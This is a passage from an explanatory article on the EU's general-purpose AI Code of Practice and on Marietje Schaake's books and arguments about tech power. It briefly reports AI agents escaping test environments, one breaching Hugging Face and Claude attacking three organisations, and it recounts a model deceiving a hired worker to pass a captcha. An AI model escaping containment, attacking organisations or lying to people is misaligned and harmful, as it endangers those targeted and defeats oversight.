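They also wanted the systemic-risk rules to apply to fewer companies than the law might soon cover. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when the Act was adopted, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would pass it within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They asked the Commission to update the threshold,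 give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or consider measures other than computing power.

Limiting the chapter to the most advanced models would spare smaller developers the cost of rules written for the largest ones, but it would also exclude less advanced models that could become dangerous.

### Does the Code leave too much to industry?

Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón (2026) argue that it does. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, they compare the Code with the AI Act and an EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. They conclude that the Code makes large technology companies "co-stewards" of regulation and so risks regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the industry it oversees. They also object to the assumption that technical fixes can solve the problems AI creates.

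They study how the documents describe the future of AI and who should govern it. This can show how much responsibility the Code gives to companies, but not whether lobbying changed a particular clause. They have good evidence on the first point. Each company writes its own safety framework, defines its own levels of risk, and decides which risks are acceptable and whether to release the model. The company makes these choices first and must then justify them to the AI Office.

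The chairs had explained their approach before this criticism appeared. In the third draft they said that specific rules had to be balanced against the flexibility to keep up with fast-changing technology, and that companies should be free to use a different method if they could show it was at least as safe. In their final statement they said that campaigners and independent experts had shaped the text as well as companies, and that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and faced legal constraints. Following the Code is also not "conclusive evidence" that a company has obeyed the law, according to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an online edition by the vice-chair Alexander Zacherl (2025).

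These answers are reasonable, but they depend on the AI Office's ability to challenge what companies tell it. The chairs' own complaints about staffing suggest that it often couldn't have done so in July 2025.

### Who has signed, and what has happened since August 2026

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. The AI Act still applies to the models these three companies sell in the EU, so they have to show compliance in some other way.

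For the first year, the AI Office could not impose penalties under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate companies, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their yearly sales. The first serious test came that summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations.

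In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. They could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

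It isn't clear that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach as soon as the AI Office began asking questions. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

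The Code gives the Commission some support here, because signatories agree to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and its five-day reporting deadline covers serious cyberattacks. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law it is meant to explain, so if the research exemption applies, the Commission may find it hard to fine either company for breaking its promise to manage systemic risk.

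## What has she written, what does she argue, and how has it been received?

Schaake's main work is *The Tech Coup*, which she wrote in English. It came out in Dutch in August 2024 and in English a month later. She argues that democratic governments have handed so much work and knowledge to technology companies that they can no longer govern those companies properly. In *De Machtscode* ("The Power Code"), a short book from April 2026, she applies the argument to AI and considers what Europe should do.

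### What she means by a coup

In *Resisting the Tech Coup*, an interview with Hendrix (2024) for the website Tech Policy Press, Schaake described the coup as a loss of power by elected governments to a wide range of companies. It has no specific date or plotters. Some of the companies are household names, but others sell spyware, build data centres or make chips, and few voters have heard of them.

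She explained how this happens in Computer Says Maybe's *Is Digitisation Killing Democracy?*, a podcast recorded after Donald Trump's return to office in 2025. A government pays a company to build or run a computer system. The government's own staff lose the skills to do the work, while the company keeps the data and technical details. When the system needs replacing, too few people in government understand it, so they hire a company again. She said that what governments called digitisation "essentially meant privatization".

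Her example was the Dutch tax authority, which gave itself six years to replace an outdated IT system and missed the deadline. Meanwhile it spent heavily on consultants to keep the old system going. Parliament could pass new tax laws but couldn't expect the authority to carry them out. This is a good example of a weak state but a less convincing example of a coup, since she named no company that had gained control over tax policy.

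### Iran, Starlink, Greyball and Pegasus

The book opens with a young Iranian whom Schaake calls Ali. She met him in a café in eastern Turkey in early 2010, after he had escaped arrest during the previous summer's protests. The protesters used their phones to show the world what the police were doing, but the authorities tracked them down through those phones. She told Hendrix that the protests were the peak of her hopes for technology. In Parliament, she later tried to limit such surveillance through export controls.

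Other cases are about what companies do with their own power. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Tech Coup*, a sympathetic review with some serious objections, picks out three of them:

- **Starlink.** During Russia's war against Ukraine, Elon Musk used his satellite internet service as a bargaining chip. This gave one businessman influence over a war, which is normally a matter for governments.
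- **Greyball.** In 2014 Uber created a tool that showed some users "ghost cars", which looked available but did not exist, near places such as police stations. The reviewer puts this down to pique at regulators, but it also had a practical use, because an inspector who can't get a car can't catch its driver breaking the rules.
- **Pegasus.** This spyware, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. NSO markets it as a tool against crime and terrorism, but governments have often used it on dissidents.

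Schaake argues that Pegasus would have been valuable against terrorists if an intelligence agency bound by privacy law had developed it. This seems too generous to intelligence agencies, since NSO sells to governments and they choose the targets. A private market does make matters worse, because it lets a government buy a tool it could never have built. But NSO's power is quite different from Musk's in Ukraine, and the word "coup" fits Starlink better than it fits a company selling to states.

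### What she wants governments to do

The Stanford Social Innovation Review finds the "public accountability extension" the most promising proposal. Under this proposal, any law that makes a public body transparent and accountable would also cover a technology company doing that body's work, so governments could no longer avoid their own rules by outsourcing. For example, if a ministry has to explain to citizens how it decides on benefits, a company that makes those decisions for it would have to do so too.

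She also wants each parliament to have its own technology experts, much as most already have a legal service. She told Hendrix that a legislator who doesn't know that spyware can infect a phone without a click won't see why it needs a law, and at present lobbyists often explain such things. The US Congress had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it stopped funding the office.

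Schaake also proposes that independent experts assess new technology before it reaches the public, and that companies be required to tell them in confidence about products that lack a sufficient research base. "We need to treat tech the way we treat medicine," she said in *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?*, a GZERO Media interview from autumn 2024. She added that governments can set conditions when they buy technology.

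Finally, she wants laws to set out principles, such as non-discrimination and transparency, and to leave regulators more room to apply them. A law that describes today's technology in detail is soon out of date. This is a change from 2015, when she complained that the EU's net neutrality law was too vague.

Schaake thinks the EU's recent technology laws are steps in the right direction, but that few of them deal directly with corporate power. In 2024 she expected it would take five to ten years to tell whether the laws had worked.

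### What the 2025 edition adds

When the book first appeared, a journalist asked Schaake whether "coup" was an exaggeration. In a new introduction to *De tech coup* (Atlas Contact, 2025), she writes that by June 2025 people were regularly asking her whether the word was strong enough.

She thought events had proved her right, mainly because Musk had gained access to masses of sensitive government data through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) while still running his companies, and because the heads of Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple were in the front row at Trump's inauguration. She also pointed out that Meta and YouTube had stopped removing false claims about the 2020 election.

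Some of Schaake's details are questionable. She says DOGE had no official mandate. Congress never voted on it, but Trump did set it up by executive order. She also says Trump scrapped Joe Biden's orders on AI and spyware on his first day. He did revoke the AI order that day, but the spyware order was not on his list of revocations.

The new introduction also raises a problem for her argument. The original book says companies gain power because governments are careless, but in 2025 an elected president was inviting them in. She answered this on *Computer Says Maybe*, saying she would accept Trump's administration using its majorities to pass laws on technology, because that process has checks and balances. She objected to letting companies decide how to reform the government. This distinction is reasonable, though it makes her complaint about the US as much about procedure and accountability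 as about Silicon Valley.

Her view of the United States had changed a great deal. Before the 2024 election, she told Hendrix she was hopeful that courts, federal agencies and the states could correct some past mistakes. In the podcast she said that, in her mind, "we've lost the US there already" as a democracy that would govern technology. She still had some hope for the states, and suggested that the EU could work with California. She argued that if enough states make their own rules, companies may come to prefer a single federal law.

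In the introduction, she expects Washington to use trade talks to weaken European technology rules, and worries that national leaders will make separate deals, as Italy's Giorgia Meloni seemed ready to do with Starlink. She asks Dutch parties to campaign on issues like the government's own use of cloud services and the safety of undersea data cables. She warns that the problem won't end when Musk or Trump leaves.

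### *De Machtscode*

The Dutch journalism platform De Correspondent published *De Machtscode* in April 2026. At 144 pages, it is less than half the length of *The Tech Coup*, and the Dutch bookshop Hoeksteen Boekhandel describes it as a pamphlet. Schools, armies and governments are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and Schaake argues that each step gives away more democratic control. She wants the Netherlands and Europe to respond politically.

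*The Tech Coup* covers everything from cryptocurrency to election software and is largely about how democracies lost control. *De Machtscode* is about AI and what one continent can do about its dependence on American and Chinese companies. Readers who reviewed *De machtscode* (2026) on the book site Goodreads describe a call for a national and European AI strategy, with collective action as well as individual choices. Among the proposals they list are:

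- testing AI before companies can sell it
- spreading knowledge of AI beyond the few places that now have it
- making enforcement more flexible
- building an EU "AI stack", meaning Europe's own supply of the technology AI depends on
- setting out visible steps towards digital sovereignty.

The first of these reuses her comparison with medicine, but the European stack would cost much more than any of the remedies in *The Tech Coup*, because it requires Europe to build an industry as well as regulate one.

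By mid-May, 94 people had rated the book, and two thirds had given it four or five stars. Among readers who agreed with her, one thought the proposals weren't quite concrete enough, another found little beyond a sense of urgency, and a third doubted that the proposals were feasible. These are only a few self-selected readers, but a short book with so many proposals probably can't explain how to carry each one out.

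She has continued to promote its argument. *De machtscode* (Brandenburg - van de Ven, 2026) announced an evening on the subject in Utrecht for 30 November, with the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis and the journalist Maurits Martijn among the speakers.

### Columns, papers and the cloud

Schaake has written shorter pieces for the *Financial Times* and the Dutch newspaper *NRC*. One of her 2025 *Financial Times* articles covered OpenAI for Countries, the company's offer to help governments introduce AI. At Stanford she wrote the paper *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest* (2022) and, with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, edited a volume on digital technologies in emerging countries.

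She was still writing for the *Financial Times* in January 2026, when she criticised the "sovereign" cloud services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were selling in Europe. The companies promise to store data within Europe and give customers control over operations. Schaake (2026), in *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model*, argues that where data is stored doesn't determine who can demand it. Under the US Cloud Act, American authorities can make an American company hand over data stored anywhere, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives US intelligence services wide powers of access.

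Customers can also lose access to services. Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, lost essential digital services and financial accounts after the US imposed sanctions on him. Buying from a European company doesn't fully solve the problem, because an American company can take it over. In November 2025 the American firm Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company that hosts the system citizens use to identify themselves for taxes and benefits.

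Schaake wants governments to write sovereignty into their contracts and to look at who owns and controls a supplier. Her division of technology into sovereign and foreign is too simple, as she partly admits. Some encryption and storage designs can protect data from everyone, including the provider, though organisations typically use them only for very sensitive work. These designs would not stop a foreign supplier from cutting off the service.

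The obvious objection to European alternatives is their price. *The Tech Coup*, an interview with Schaake in the Danish future-trends magazine FARSIGHT, warns at the outset that using technology on Europe's own terms will come at a cost. On *Computer Says Maybe*, she called the question of price fair and replied that governments, hospitals and universities already pay American companies enormous sums, some of which could go to European ones. But she gave no figures, and a hospital would still have to pay for its present system while moving to a new one.

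Schaake blames the EU itself, as well as Washington and Silicon Valley, for Europe's position. In *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle*, she and Max von Thun count the EU's own "flawed competitiveness obsession" among the threats. She has defended the EU's two main laws on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. Her podcast for the Brookings Institution, *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025), covered the Trump administration's attacks on them. By May 2026 she was warning that the "rule of code" was replacing the rule of law, according to the summary of Klonick, Frazier and Schaake's (2026) podcast for Lawfare, *An EU-perspective on America’s Approach to AI with Marietje Schaake*.

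### Catastrophic AI risk

In *AI bedreigt de democratie* (Willemse, 2023), an interview for the Dutch magazine *Maarten!*, the historian Maarten van Rossem asked Schaake how afraid people should be of AI. She said she didn't belong to the "alarmist school" that fears the end of humanity. But she did explain the worry about loss of control, saying that AI systems can do things their makers did not predict.

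Her example was a model that got past a captcha, a test meant to keep out bots, by hiring a person online and claiming to have poor eyesight. She said it had done this without instructions, but the researchers evaluating the model had operated the hiring website for it and given it hints.

That mistake rather supports her main point that outsiders can't easily check alarming claims about AI because a few companies hold nearly all the information. The same year, she argued that governments can't regulate AI without corporate transparency. In the interview, she called for global oversight and for public computing power and data, so that independent researchers could test what companies say. Her remedy doesn't depend on which camp is right, because secrecy is a problem whether the danger is discrimination today or a system that later escapes its makers' control.

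She later helped write the EU's code on systemic risk, which covers some of the dangers the "alarmists" worry about. But she still talks mainly about democracy. In November 2026, Ortega quoted her in *La IA pone en riesgo las democracias tal y como las conocemos* as saying that AI puts democracies as we know them at risk.

### What reviewers thought

Reviews of *The Tech Coup* have been mostly favourable. In *Book Review*, Kolbe-Guyot wrote that probably no other book more deserved a place on her readers' list that year, partly because of Musk's role in the new US government. In *Unelected Digital Sovereigns?*, Adeusi called it a "well-informed and urgent call to action".

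Some of the praise comes from people close to Schaake. Adeusi is also at Stanford, and *The Tech Coup: Technology Must Serve Democracy* (2024) is by a friend of Schaake's, a former technology chief of *The New York Times*, who calls Schaake's book essential reading, "even where I disagree".

The Stanford Social Innovation Review, which also has ties to her university, is more critical. Its reviewer objects that Schaake offers little advice on how to win support for her proposals, particularly in the United States, where many voters distrust regulation, and thinks she is too polite to the voters who keep electing the politicians she blames. Schaake's answer on *Computer Says Maybe* was that big reforms often begin with ideas that sound outrageous, and that "you have to prepare for momentum and create it". This is a good reason to publish a proposal early, but it doesn't explain how to win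 a majority, which is a surprising omission given her ten years of seeking votes in the European Parliament.

Her remedies also depend on expertise she says governments have lost. She replies that governments should invest in it, and says the belief that they can't innovate has been very useful to Silicon Valley. In the book she points to the US Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the federal government. In January 2025 Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the base for Musk's project. In-house experts can make a government less dependent on companies, though its leaders can still misuse what they build.

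She told GZERO Media that under regulation, innovation "may have to suffer a little bit" for the common good, though she doesn't specify how much. She also said that rules can encourage innovation, as climate targets did with electric cars. But she recognises that regulation can burden the wrong people, and thinks it a problem that the EU's data protection law treats a local swimming pool the same way as Google.

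One Goodreads reader of *De Machtscode* asked why anyone should trust Europe more than America or China. Critics who share that doubt can point out that in 2025 Schaake held up Brazil and its Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes as examples to follow (Gouvea de Andrade, 2025). The year before, Moraes had blocked the social network X nationwide for more than a month, and his opponents accused him of censorship.

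Her own examples also include abuses by governments. She notes in the book that Google began deleting records of visits to abortion clinics after some US states moved to prosecute women for seeking abortions. In *Maarten!* she brought up the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. She blamed the government's blind trust in algorithms and complained that companies escape the consequences of such failures while politicians eventually face them, but in this case the tax authority made the decisions.

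She replies to this kind of objection that good technology laws bind governments as well as companies, and that she blames political leaders at least as much as Silicon Valley. The EU's data protection law allows fines against public bodies, and her accountability extension would keep a government responsible for work it outsources. Neither would help much against a government that ignores its own courts, which is what she fears in the United States.
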